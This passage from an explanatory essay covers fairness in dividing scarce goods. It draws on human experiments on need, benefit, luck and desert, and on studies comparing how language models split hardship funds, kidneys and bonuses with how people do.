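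Outside the laboratory, it can also be unclear whether something is a need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow the example of a sculptor who works in very expensive materials. The sculptor's claim to them could be a matter of need, taste or productivity. If Ana asks the hardship fund for 200 dollars to have her piano tuned, it sounds like a taste until she mentions that she teaches piano. In a follow-up written with Yaari, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, Bar-Hillel (1992) reports that people gave more to the less efficient user when the good met a need, and more to the more efficient user when it gave pleasure. The paper concludes that it is hard to predict what people would call just, because real problems seldom make clear whether a good meets a need or gives pleasure.

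People are less sure what to do about beliefs. When Jones and Smith only believed that the fruits had different vitamin contents, and nobody knew the true figures, 34% of respondents split both fruits evenly and 51% equalised the vitamins each man believed he was getting. In a simpler case, a frient must divide a 1,000-dollar estate between two brothers. One is convinced it is worth 1,200 dollars and the other 800, and neither will learn what the other received. About half the respondents gave each brother 500 dollars. The rest gave 600 to the brother with the higher estimate and 400 to the other, so that each would think he had received half. For a hardship fund, ignoring such beliefs seems better, because Ana's rent is the same whether or not she overestimates what is in the bank.

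### Giving your own money to people in need

The fruit didn't belong to the respondents, so they gave up nothing by being generous to Smith. Dictator games test whether people still respond to need when they could keep the money themselves. Eckel and Grossman (1996), in *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games*, let students divide ten dollars in private. Some could share it with an anonymous student and others with the American Red Cross. On average, the first group gave about a tenth of the money and the second about three tenths.

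The Red Cross serves people in need, but it is also famous and trusted, and giving to it may feel better than giving to a student. Brañas-Garza (2006), in *Poverty in Dictator Games*, came closer to isolating need by telling dictators that the recipients were poor. The dictators gave more, and more still when the gift would arrive as medicine instead of cash. That second increase fits the fruit results, because recipients can spend cash on a need or a taste but can use medicine only for a need.

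Self-interest made these gifts smaller, so their size is a poor guide to what a model should recommend. The direction of the change is better evidence, and it matches the choices of the fruit respondents, who gave up nothing themselves.

### Equality, envy and the worst off

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hosseini and Khanna gave models ten division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007. In each, a few people with different preferences must share three to six indivisible items and sometimes a little money. They judged the answers by several criteria, and one of their examples shows how the criteria differ. Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing a bicycle, a desk and a heater. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Ben at 35, 40 and 25.

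- Equitability: the gap between how much each person values their own share is as small as possible. If Ana gets the heater and Ben the bicycle, each has 35 points.
- Envy-freeness: nobody would rather have someone else's share. If Ana gets the bicycle and Ben the desk, neither wants to swap, since Ana values the desk at only 20 and Ben values the bicycle at 35, less than his 40 for the desk.
- Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous: the person with the least has as much as possible. If Ana gets the bicycle and Ben gets the rest, they have 45 and 65, and in every other division someone has 40 or less. Ana would envy Ben, though, because she values his share at 55.
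- Highest total: Ana gets the bicycle and the heater, worth 80 to her, and Ben gets the desk, worth 40.

The equitable division leaves the desk unused, and both people would be better off with the envy-free one, which gives them 45 and 40. This illustrates a standard objection to equality as a goal in itself, that it can require taking something from everyone. With the fruit, respondents avoided the problem by choosing the highest equal benefit that both men could have.

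The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was told to find the fairest division and answered every problem 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers across the ten problems that met each criterion, and one answer can meet several criteria.

| Who answered | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
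| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |

Comparing people with models is safer than comparing the two kinds of division, because people and models faced the same problems. People found the equitable division three to five times as often as the models did. Their rates of 43.8% for envy-free divisions and 30.7% for equitable ones don't show that they care more about envy than about equality, since most problems had several envy-free divisions and only one equitable one.

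In one problem, three people can receive items that they value at 45, 40 and 45, and five units of money are left over. Giving the money to the person with 40 makes everyone equal and wastes nothing. Of the human respondents, 55% did this. GPT-4o did it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models in none.

Some of this apparent indifference to equality was probably failure to find the equal division. The models tended to hand out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, and they made mistakes when comparing the values. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one in more than 60% of its answers on each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% on four of the five. These two models seem to have preferred equality but been unable to construct an equal division themselves. Gemini and Llama almost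 never chose the equal division, even from the menu. Later models are much better at arithmetic, which makes the menu results more useful as a guide to what a model favours.

The points in these problems measure how much each person values an item, which is closer to liking than to need. Given the results of the fruit experiment, we shouldn't assume that the same models would divide a vitamin or a rent fund the same way.

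### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released June 2025) used scenarios from earlier studies of people to test how AI models choose which of two patients should get one kidney. The models were told that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who misses out will probably die within a year, so the two patients' needs are about equal. Being younger mostly means having more years to gain, which is a matter of benefit. If a patient has dependent children, other people also have a stake in the outcome. On Broome's view, that can be a reason to choose the patient without strengthening the patient's own claim. A patient's past drinking might affect how much they would benefit, or whether they are at fault for their need.

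The study tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models generally sided with the human majority by favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models disagreed about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. When the choice was between a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97% of its answers.

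Larger differences appeared when several facts had to be weighed at once. Dickerson and colleagues created eight patient profiles by varying age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). They then compared the choices of 289 people with those of the models on all 28 pairs. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the other facts.

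A model that lets one fact override all others passes any test in which only that fact changes. It fails the sensitivity test for every other fact whenever the overriding fact also differs, because nothing can outweigh it. The equal splitter ignores those other facts too, along with the one this model responds to.

In a further set of cases, when one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people agreed with each other, and the models agreed with them. When the patients' advantages conflicted, the models often departed from the majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. Many people think a five-year wait strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney, even though that patient won't necessarily live longer with it, so the disagreement over waiting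 time isn't about who would benefit more.

### Coin flips

The models were also more decisive than people. Across the 14 simplest pairs, people's answers went against the human majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. Some difference is unsurprising, because repeated answers from one model are not a population. But when Dickerson and colleagues added an option to flip a coin, people used it in most of the scenarios and models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

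Training did more to correct how often the models were undecided than to correct which cases they were undecided about. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. When the models had to choose a patient, the best one, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58% of new decisions to 77%, about as well as a simple decision tree. When they could flip a coin instead, the fine-tuned models started to do so, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

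A newer study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), seems to find the opposite. It describes two kidney patients who are identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. That patient has stopped and now has the same prospects as the other. Of the people who read such cases, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient who never had the habit. The models chose "decide randomly" in 82.6% of their answers.

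This study covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning:

- from 2026, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, and Gemma 4 31B;
- from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout;
- from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B.

Llama 4 Scout was the clearest exception, almost always choosing the patient without the habit. The preference for chance was also weaker, at 64% of answers, when each question came in a fresh conversation.

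Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different facts the two studies gave about patients. In the earlier study, patients differed in age, health or dependents, and the models acted on those differences. In the newer one, patients differed only in a past habit, and the models mostly did not count it, although they agreed with people that the patient was responsible for the habit. The researchers also ruled out the wording as the cause by retesting five of the models with "flip a coin" in place of "decide randomly". The models chose "flip a coin" 73.5% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the original wording. Their explanation is plausible, but the two studies share only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so a change between generations of models could account for some of the difference.

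If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome would recommend a lottery, so a model that proposes one has reached a conclusion rather than failed to decide. The models in the newer study seem to have judged the claims equal, a defensible view that most of the human respondents rejected. Indecision would be more useful in the contested cases of the earlier study, where people disagreed about how to weigh a parent's children against another patient's youth and the models mostly just picked one patient.

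The newer study also included a hip replacement, where smoking affects how much the operation would help because it raises the risk of infection and slow healing. The models chose the non-smoker in 23% of their answers, compared with 16% for the kidney and 12% for a lung cancer treatment. Most of that rise came from a few models. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip cases but chose at random in every kidney and lung case. The difference wasn't statistically significant across all the models, and most of them barely responded to smoking's effect on the operation's benefit, which a surgeon would want to consider.

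### When need and benefit conflict

Need and benefit conflict most sharply when the person who needs more can do little with what they get. In the fruit problem, this happens when Smith's body extracts only 9.1 milligrams from each piece. To benefit both men equally, Jones gets two grapefruit and Smith gets everything else, which gives each about 200 milligrams. Their total is then 400 milligrams, out of a possible 1,309 or so. Equal benefit was still the most popular answer, but its support fell from 82% to 38%. Another 27% of respondents gave each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which gives Smith about 36 milligrams less than equal benefit would and Jones 400 more.

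Choosing equality reduces the total from its maximum by 11% when Smith's figure is 50, 44% when it is 20 and 69% when it is 9.1. Respondents were willing to give up a large share of the total for equality, but most stopped choosing it somewhere between a 44% and a 69% loss.

Maximin has no such stopping point. At s = 1, it leaves Jones with about a quarter of one grapefruit, and each man gets 24 milligrams. At s = 0, Smith gains nothing from any division, so maximin ranks all divisions equally and allows Jones to have everything. A tiny change in Smith's metabolism can therefore determine whether Jones gets almost none of the fruit or all of it, which is hard to defend. Prioritarianism avoids this by giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but never unlimited weight, so a large enough gain for Jones can outweigh a small loss for Smith. It fits the respondents' answers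 fairly well but doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get.

The hardship fund can produce the same conflict. Suppose Ana owes 5,000 dollars and her landlord will evict her on Friday unless she pays in full, while 1,200 dollars would clear Ben's bills. Ana's need is greater than before, but the whole fund wouldn't save her home. A model that has learned "the worse the threat, the larger the share" would still give her the money. It should first find out whether the landlord would accept part of the debt, or whether 1,200 dollars could pay for a deposit somewhere cheaper. If the money can't help with the rent, her larger debt is a poor reason to give her a larger share.

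### When the request does not say which governs

A caseworker who asks a model to divide the fund "sensibly" hasn't said whether to help the tenant in the worst position or to do the most good overall. What is being distributed often suggests an answer. A hardship fund is for people in need, a training grant is usually for people who will use the training, and a box of donated novels can reasonably be divided by taste. It also helps to work out the division under each criterion before choosing one, since the results may be the same. When Ana owes 900 dollars, preventing her eviction is probably both the most urgent and the most beneficial use of the money, so the model doesn't have to choose between need and benefit.

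If the criteria disagree, *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) examines a useful fallback for divisible goods, which is to meet everyone's subsistence needs and then share the remainder equally. If Ana's rent is the only urgent bill, she gets 900 dollars for it and the two tenants split the other 300 equally, so Ana gets 1,050 and Ben gets 150. The original example's split of 900 and 300 instead treats the rent money as Ana's whole share. Someone could defend either split. The fallback requires enough money to cover the urgent needs and some agreement on which needs are urgent, so it doesn't help when Ana owes 5,000 dollars.

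Leaving the criterion to the model's habits is risky because they may not match the asker's purpose. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models they tested favoured the highest total more strongly, and produced fewer envy-free divisions, when the prompt didn't ask them to be fair. For the fund, a better default is for the model to put urgent need first, provided the money would do some good, and tell the caseworker it has done so. It can give its figures and add one sentence on what would change them, such as "If the aim is to clear as many debts as possible, Ben should get more." With a kidney or a flat, where a wrong guess leaves one person with nothing, the model should ask which aim applies before recommending anyone.

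## Effort, luck and fault

Ben received the charity's whole prize because he recruited forty people, while Ana's loan to her brother raised the question of whether her rent arrears should count in full. Both cases involve desert. People get credit for effort or contribution, and blame for hardship they brought on themselves. Someone can accept one of these principles and reject the other. A manager might pay bonuses strictly by results and still think an ambulance should reach a drunk driver as quickly as it would reach anyone else.

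Credit is ambiguous because it can be for effort or for contribution, and someone can work hard but produce little. Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules. A runner who trips a metre before the line may have deserved to win, but whoever crosses first is entitled to the medal. Need differs from both, since someone may badly need help they have done nothing to deserve.

### One bonus, three divisions

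Suppose Rosa and Tom sell broadband door to door, and their employer pays part of each sale into a shared bonus pot, which holds 1,200 dollars this month. Rosa worked 40 hours and Tom worked 20, but the employer assigned their districts by lottery and Tom got a much better one. Each hour of his work added 36 dollars to the pot and each hour of Rosa's added 12, so he contributed 720 dollars and she contributed 480. Nobody promised either of them a particular amount, and their manager asks a language model how to divide the money.

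Three fairness ideals dominate the research on cases like this. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) gives a formula for each, where q is a person's hours, a is the dollars each hour brings in, and X is the whole pot.

- Egalitarian: everyone gets the same, whatever they did. Rosa gets X / 2 = 600 dollars.
- Responsibility-based: people answer for their choices but not for their luck. Rosa gets X × q(Rosa) / (q(Rosa) + q(Tom)) = 1,200 × 40/60 = 800 dollars.
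- Libertarian: people keep what they produced, luck included. Rosa gets a(Rosa) × q(Rosa) = 12 × 40 = 480 dollars.

All three ideals treat like cases alike, so a model that followed any of them would pass a test that only swapped the names. They differ in which facts should change the division. An egalitarian ignores both the hours and the districts, a libertarian responds to both, and someone with the responsibility-based ideal responds only to the hours. A single case may not show which ideal a model follows. If Tom's district had been only twice as good as Rosa's, at 30 dollars an hour against 15, each would have brought in 600 dollars, and the egalitarian and the libertarian would both have split the pot evenly. A tester has to vary the hours and the districts separately to tell the ideals apart.

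The responsibility-based ideal also requires a view about what people control. The economist James Konow calls this ideal the accountability principle. Under it, a fair share should vary with what a person can influence, such as work effort, but not with what they can't reasonably influence, such as a physical handicap. Tom's hours seem less within his control once we learn that he leaves early to look after his father. Talent is harder to judge. If Rosa sells more than her colleagues because she is naturally charming, she seems to deserve no credit for it under the accountability principle, though many people who believe in rewarding merit would give her some.

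### Earned money in the laboratory

Dictators become much less generous once they have earned the money. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) notes that dictators in earlier, completely anonymous games still shared about 40% of the time. In its own experiment, dictators first earned 10 or 40 dollars, depending on their score on a quiz. When not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, more than nine in ten dictators kept everything, and nobody gave away more than a fifth. It's hard to know how much of this reflects a view about fairness. The dictators may have felt that the quiz gave them a right to the money, or it may only have given them a good excuse for keeping it.

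Spectators have no stake in how the money is split, so they don't need an excuse for their choice. Konow had students in Los Angeles divide the earnings of two other people who had done a paid task, and the students mostly matched each person's pay to that person's performance, according to *Attitudes to inequality*, a 2022 review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues.

Cappelen and colleagues studied how many people hold each ideal when their own money is at stake. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about 50 dollars at the time, and let them invest up to 200 in each of two games. They doubled some students' investments and quadrupled others', at random. They then paired the students anonymously, and each student proposed how to divide what the pair had produced. On average, students offered the other player 27%, and 31% of the offers were zero.

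The average offer says nothing about which ideal the students held. Whatever an ideal awards to one player in a pair it takes from the other, so fair offers average one half under all three. Cappelen and colleagues therefore looked at how each student's offers changed with the investments and the returns. They assumed that a student would keep

k = m + γX/β

where m is the amount the student considers fair for themselves, X is the pair's income, γ is how much the student cares about money and β is how much they care about fairness. The second term is the selfish part, and it shrinks as β grows. The best fit had 43.5% egalitarians, 38.1% with the responsibility-based ideal and 18.4% libertarians. With so few students, each figure has a standard error of seven to nine percentage points, and the method sorted everyone into one of the three groups whether or not they belonged there.

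### Norway, the United States and Cornell

A spectator experiment removes self-interest by having people divide money between others. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 members of the public in Norway and 1,000 in the United States. Each spectator decided the pay of two online workers who had done the same job, one of whom had 6 dollars and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the money, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. The rest were also told of a lottery, but every dollar they gave the loser cost the winner two.

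When a lottery decided which worker got the money and redistribution was free, 78.4% of the Norwegian spectators and 53.5% of the American spectators split it equally. When productivity decided, only 35.6% and 15.3% did. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their incomes divided by the total, so a 3–3 split scores 0 and a 6–0 split scores 1. Rewarding productivity instead of luck raised the coefficient by 0.15 in Norway and 0.20 in the United States. Making redistribution expensive raised it by only 0.05 and 0.01, which suggests that spectators cared much more about why one worker had the money than about how much the pair would end up with.

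No spectator saw both kinds of case, so Almås and colleagues inferred the ideals from differences between groups. They classed spectators as egalitarians if they split equally even when productivity had decided the winner, and as libertarians if they let a lottery winner keep everything. They estimated the share of "meritocrats", their name for people with the responsibility-based ideal, as the increase in the share of spectators who gave the winner more when productivity, rather than a lottery, had decided. "Libertarian" may be too strong a word for some of them, since a spectator who lets a lottery winner keep everything might think that a lottery is a fair procedure, or that the matter is none of their business.

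Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, put similar choices to 271 MBA students at Cornell University, as a sample of people likely to end up running companies. Workers had five minutes to complete as many encryptions as they could. The experimenters paired them at random and provisionally gave the winner of each pair 6 dollars and the loser nothing. In one condition a coin flip decided the winner, and in another the winner was whoever had completed more encryptions. The students knew the method and the winner but not the scores. These two conditions form a minimal pair for luck and performance, because the task and the 6–0 gap are the same and only the reason for the gap differs. They don't separate effort from talent, since a worker can win by trying harder or by being quick with codes.

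The students' first decisions produced an average Gini of 0.43 after a coin flip and 0.61 after a contest, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 in pooled data from four samples of the American public. The students left a lucky winner with about 4.30 of the 6 dollars, and the public left about 3.90. This difference is less certain than the averages suggest, because the students' choices after a coin flip were statistically indistinguishable from those in two of the four samples. The groups differed more clearly in how they responded to the cost of redistribution. When half of every dollar moved was lost, the students' Gini rose by 0.21, while the American public in the 2020 experiment had hardly responded.

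The table shows the estimated percentage of people with each ideal.

| Who decided | Egalitarian | Responsibility-based | Libertarian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian business students, 2007 | 43.5 | 38.1 | 18.4 | Not allowed for |
| Norwegian public, 2020 | 35.6 | 42.5 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| American public, 2020 | 15.3 | 37.5 | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| Cornell MBA students, 2026 | 9.9 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 44.3 |

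The top row comes from a different design, so it is safest to compare only the other three. The choices of the large "other" group at Cornell weren't random. When Preuss and colleagues used every decision instead of only the first, about a fifth of all the students let a lucky winner keep some advantage, but a smaller one than they allowed a better performer. Many of these students left a better performer with all 6 dollars and moved one or two dollars after a coin flip. Someone with that view would probably give Rosa an amount between the three simple answers.

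The pattern is similar worldwide on average, but the disagreement is wider. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues ran the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries for *Fairness Across the World* (2025). The average Gini was 0.366 after a lottery, 0.417 when redistribution was costly and 0.678 when the better worker had won, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. In China and India, however, most people opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance, as AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reported when the study appeared in a journal in September 2026. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that he regards meritocracy as a Western idea, not a global one (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*).

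### Who deserves help?

None of the workers in these experiments was in trouble, but when people decide whom to help, they also consider how the trouble started. In *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot used a national survey to study which groups the public thinks deserve support, and why. Researchers now usually use five criteria to describe how people judge who deserves support: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need.

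| Criterion | What people ask about Ana | Should it affect her share of a hardship fund? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Did she cause this herself? | Disputed |
| Attitude | Is she grateful and cooperative? | Hardly ever, since a rude letter doesn't make her debt smaller |
| Reciprocity | Has she contributed, or will she? | Yes if members pay into the fund for one another; otherwise doubtful |
| Identity | Is she one of us? | No, unless the fund is for a particular group |
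| Need | How badly off is she? | Yes |

In *Making the Difference in Social Europe* (2006), van Oorschot found much the same ranking across Europe. People considered the elderly most deserving, closely followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and then immigrants. The criteria fit this order well. Nobody chooses to grow old, and most old people have paid taxes for decades, whereas many voters suspect the unemployed of not trying. But because the criteria vary together across these groups, we can't tell from the ranking alone how much each one matters.

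Experiments can instead change the description of a single person, as the political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen did in *Crowding Out Culture* (2014) with samples of Americans and Danes. Some respondents read about a man on welfare who had always worked until he was injured on the job and who wanted to go back. Others read about a healthy man who had never had a regular job and wasn't motivated to find one. Given either description, Americans and Danes held nearly the same views about welfare for the man, although they differed when they knew nothing about him. The descriptions still change control, attitude and reciprocity all at once. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 spectator experiment, in which Americans and Norwegians had identical facts and still disagreed. Perhaps people agree more about helping the unlucky than about dividing a prize.

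IPSP's policy brief *Value in equality* (2025) describes a newer experiment in which the effort of the poor was the biggest influence on how much both rich and poor respondents would redistribute. It adds that racial antagonism also matters when rich ethnic majorities decide to restrict redistribution.

Most moral theories reject identity as a criterion. A utilitarian counts a stranger's eviction as heavily as a neighbour's. Under Hare's test, a caseworker who favours "people like us" would have to accept a rule that turned them away wherever they were the outsider. Anyone who objects to unequal luck has an especially strong reason to reject identity as a criterion, because people choose hardly anything less than the ethnic group they are born into. Some philosophers defend special duties to family or fellow citizens, and Nozick lets owners favour whomever they like, but neither exception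 covers a caseworker handing out other people's money to tenants of the same city.

If identity matters only as a sign of reciprocity, because newcomers have paid less into shared funds, the caseworker can look up what each applicant has paid, and identity should then make no further difference. But people's views often go beyond reciprocity. Huang and Mo (2023) report in *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon* that many people outside rich Western democracies consider gender, racial and religious hierarchies fair and see no need to redistribute because of them, though people everywhere objected to inequality that came from family wealth.

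### Should fault reduce a claim?

Luck egalitarians think justice should remove inequalities that come from bad luck but not those that come from people's own choices. They build on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck, such as a meteorite hitting your house, and option luck, such as losing a bet you chose to make. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), G. A. Cohen argues that egalitarians should aim to eliminate disadvantages for which the sufferer isn't responsible. He credits Dworkin with bringing into egalitarianism the strongest idea of its opponents on the right, that of choice and responsibility. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), Richard Arneson argues that people should face equally good sets of options over their lives. If they do, he thinks, inequality that results from their voluntary choices is not unjust.

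The main argument for this view is that treating the two needs alike makes some people pay for other people's choices. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same wages and the same rent, and Ana bets her rent money on a horse and loses. If the fund covers her loss, less is left for Ben, who never agreed to the bet and wouldn't have shared the winnings.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarians abandon people who have been imprudent. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and lies injured at the roadside. She argues that, on a strict luck egalitarian view, he has no claim of justice on the paramedics and they may leave him to die. The view also treats some sensible choices as gambles, implying that a woman who gives up paid work to raise children has chosen her low income and that a family in an earthquake zone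 has chosen its risk.

Anderson thinks that the people who do qualify fare little better, because they get help for being inferior. She imagines officials sending them a cheque with a letter explaining that they are too untalented for anyone to want their work. Officials also have to pry into applicants' lives and judge them to decide who qualifies. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff similarly describes the shame of having to prove that you failed to find a job through lack of ability, not lack of effort. A model that asks Ana why she lent the money, and whether that was wise, would be conducting that sort of inquiry.

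Anderson would instead guarantee everyone, for life and whatever they have done, what they need to live as an equal citizen. Others wouldn't have to refund a gambler's losses, but they would have to keep the gambler fed, housed and treated when ill.

Arneson replied in *Luck Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* (2000) by adding responsibility to prioritarianism, so that helping people matters somewhat less if they are to blame for their trouble. On this view, the injured driver still has a claim to help despite his bad driving, because he is so badly off. Other luck egalitarians answer that their theory is only about fairness, and that compassion is reason enough to send the ambulance. The driver is then treated, but as a kindness, which is part of what Anderson objected to.

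Another reply is that few people are as much at fault as they appear. The economist John Roemer proposes judging people's choices against those of others in similar circumstances. If steelworkers typically smoke for more years than professors, a steelworker and a professor who each smoked for the typical time in their occupation would be equally to blame. This makes the judgement fairer but requires far more information than an application form contains.

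Arneson's weighting is probably the best general answer, but like Broome's formula it can work badly when help is useless below a certain amount. Suppose Ana's claim is three times as strong as Ben's, and we halve it because she was careless. Her share of the hardship fund falls from 900 dollars to 1,200 × 1.5 / 2.5 = 720 dollars. The landlord still evicts her, even though the fund has spent most of its money on her. It would be better to pay her whole rent or use the money for something else.

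### Human judgments as a target

A developer who wants a model to divide money fairly might train it to match people's average answer, but that can produce a division hardly anyone supports. Across the four samples of the American public that Preuss and colleagues used, the mean Gini after a lottery was 0.30 but the median was 0.05. The typical spectator split the money almost equally, while a sizeable minority left the winner with everything. A model trained to match the mean would give the winner about $3.90 and the loser $2.10, which neither group considers fair.

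The target also depends on whose views the model is trained on. A model trained on the views of Cornell's MBA students would allow more inequality than one trained on those of Norwegians, and one trained on Norwegian ten-year-olds would be more egalitarian than one trained on Norwegian teenagers. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues cite evidence that even a spell of unemployment makes people less willing to recognise what others have earned. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (2026), warn against treating fairness ideals as fixed types, because the same person may apply different ones depending on the setting and the framing of the question. For example, a spectator who leaves an online worker with 6 dollars might well divide a rent fund by need.

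Even a stable majority can be wrong. If a developer copied the public's ranking of deserving groups, the model would learn to put immigrants last. So the developer has to decide which human criteria to keep before collecting the answers, and has to make that decision on moral grounds because survey results can't settle it.

Human data are more useful for finding out which facts to test and in which direction each should change a person's share. Under all three ideals, Rosa's share of the bonus shouldn't fall because she worked more hours, so a tester can mark a fall as an error without choosing among them. Whether her share should rise depends on the ideal, so to judge that the tester needs to know what the employer meant the bonus to reward.

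Judging how a model treats fault requires more caution. Most people counted a kidney patient's past habit against them, and the models mostly didn't. A tester who used the majority view as the standard would mark the models wrong, but Anderson would probably agree with them. The tester can still check whether a model follows the fund's policy. If the charity's rules give half weight to debts that tenants brought on themselves, the model can apply that rule, but it should also tell the caseworker that 720 dollars won't keep Ana in her flat.

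## How models weigh the cause of hardship against the claimant's name

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) varied the cause of hardship and the claimant's name in the same requests for aid, so we can compare how much each one changes a model's decisions. The difference matters because a hardship fund can defend paying less to tenants who caused their own arrears, though Anderson would object, but not to tenants whose names sound Black or Asian.

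### The appeals

Lukk wrote 15 stories by hand, five each about medical bills, rent and the cost of education, after studying 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each story has five versions that differ only in the paragraph about how the need arose. In one story, the writer has no working car, has had to drop most of their shifts and is two months behind on the rent.

- No cause: the writer mentions the lack of transport and doesn't explain it.
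- Structural: a road accident wrecked the car.
- Self-caused: the writer put off having engine trouble checked until the car broke down.
- Stigmatised: the writer was caught drink-driving and had an accident.
- Redeemed: the same thing happened, but the writer takes responsibility and has started counselling.

The debt is the same in all five versions. Each letter is signed with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian name, male or female, for 600 appeals in all. Only the name signals race or gender, and Lukk chose names that people rate as about equally competent and hardworking.

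The study tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and the older GPT-4o, with extended reasoning switched off or kept very short. Each model rated single appeals from 1 to 5 for funding priority, ranked sets of two, four or five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each set.

Some sets are open comparisons, in which Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim might all send identical letters. In a disguised comparison, each of the four has a different story, so the set looks more like the letters a charity normally receives. Across all the disguised sets, each group's names appear equally often with each story, so no group can come out ahead just because it had sadder stories.

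### What the cause was worth

When all five versions of a letter compete, an even split gives each claimant 2,000 dollars. On average, the models gave a claimant with a structural cause 469 dollars more than one with a self-caused problem, who got 691 dollars more than one with a stigmatised cause. A claimant with a stigmatised cause got 795 dollars more if they had taken a step such as counselling.

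| What differs between claimants | Even share | Average gap | Gap as a share of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural or self-caused need | $2,000 | $469 | 23% |
| Self-caused or stigmatised need | $2,000 | $691 | 35% |
| Stigmatised need, with or without redemption | $2,000 | $795 | 40% |
| Race, open comparison | $2,500 | $36 | 1.4% |
| Race, disguised comparison | $2,500 | $121 | 4.8% |
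| Gender, open comparison | $5,000 | $25 | 0.5% |
| Gender, disguised comparison | $5,000 | $102 | 2.0% |

If anything, the table understates the contrast. The gaps by cause are all in the stated direction, but the figures for names average the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favours, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out.

The order of the causes also held in every model and task, except that Mistral Large rated structural and self-caused need about the same. The size of the redemption premium is less certain, because Grok 4.20 gave redeemed claimants an extra $3,508, while the other 13 models averaged about $590.

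The cause of a problem is evidence about what the money will do, so a model that considers it isn't necessarily just assigning blame. Someone who is still drinking may lose the next job too, so paying this month's rent may help them for less time. Counselling makes the money more likely to have a lasting effect, even though the claimant is just as much at fault for the drink-driving.

Lukk repeated part of the test with a criterion added to the instructions. In the disguised sets, the median model's premium for redemption rose from 100 dollars to 433 when the criterion was who would benefit most, and to 467 when it was who was most deserving. The gap between structural and self-caused need rose from 165 dollars to 280 under the first criterion and 381 under the second. Lukk labels the first criterion "need", but its wording is about capacity to benefit. It raised the redemption premium almost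 as much as the second did, which fits the idea that the models treat recovery partly as a sign that the money will help. The dollar figures in the table come from a prompt that mentions only "funding priority", so a charity that explained its purpose should expect different figures.

### Deservingness alignment

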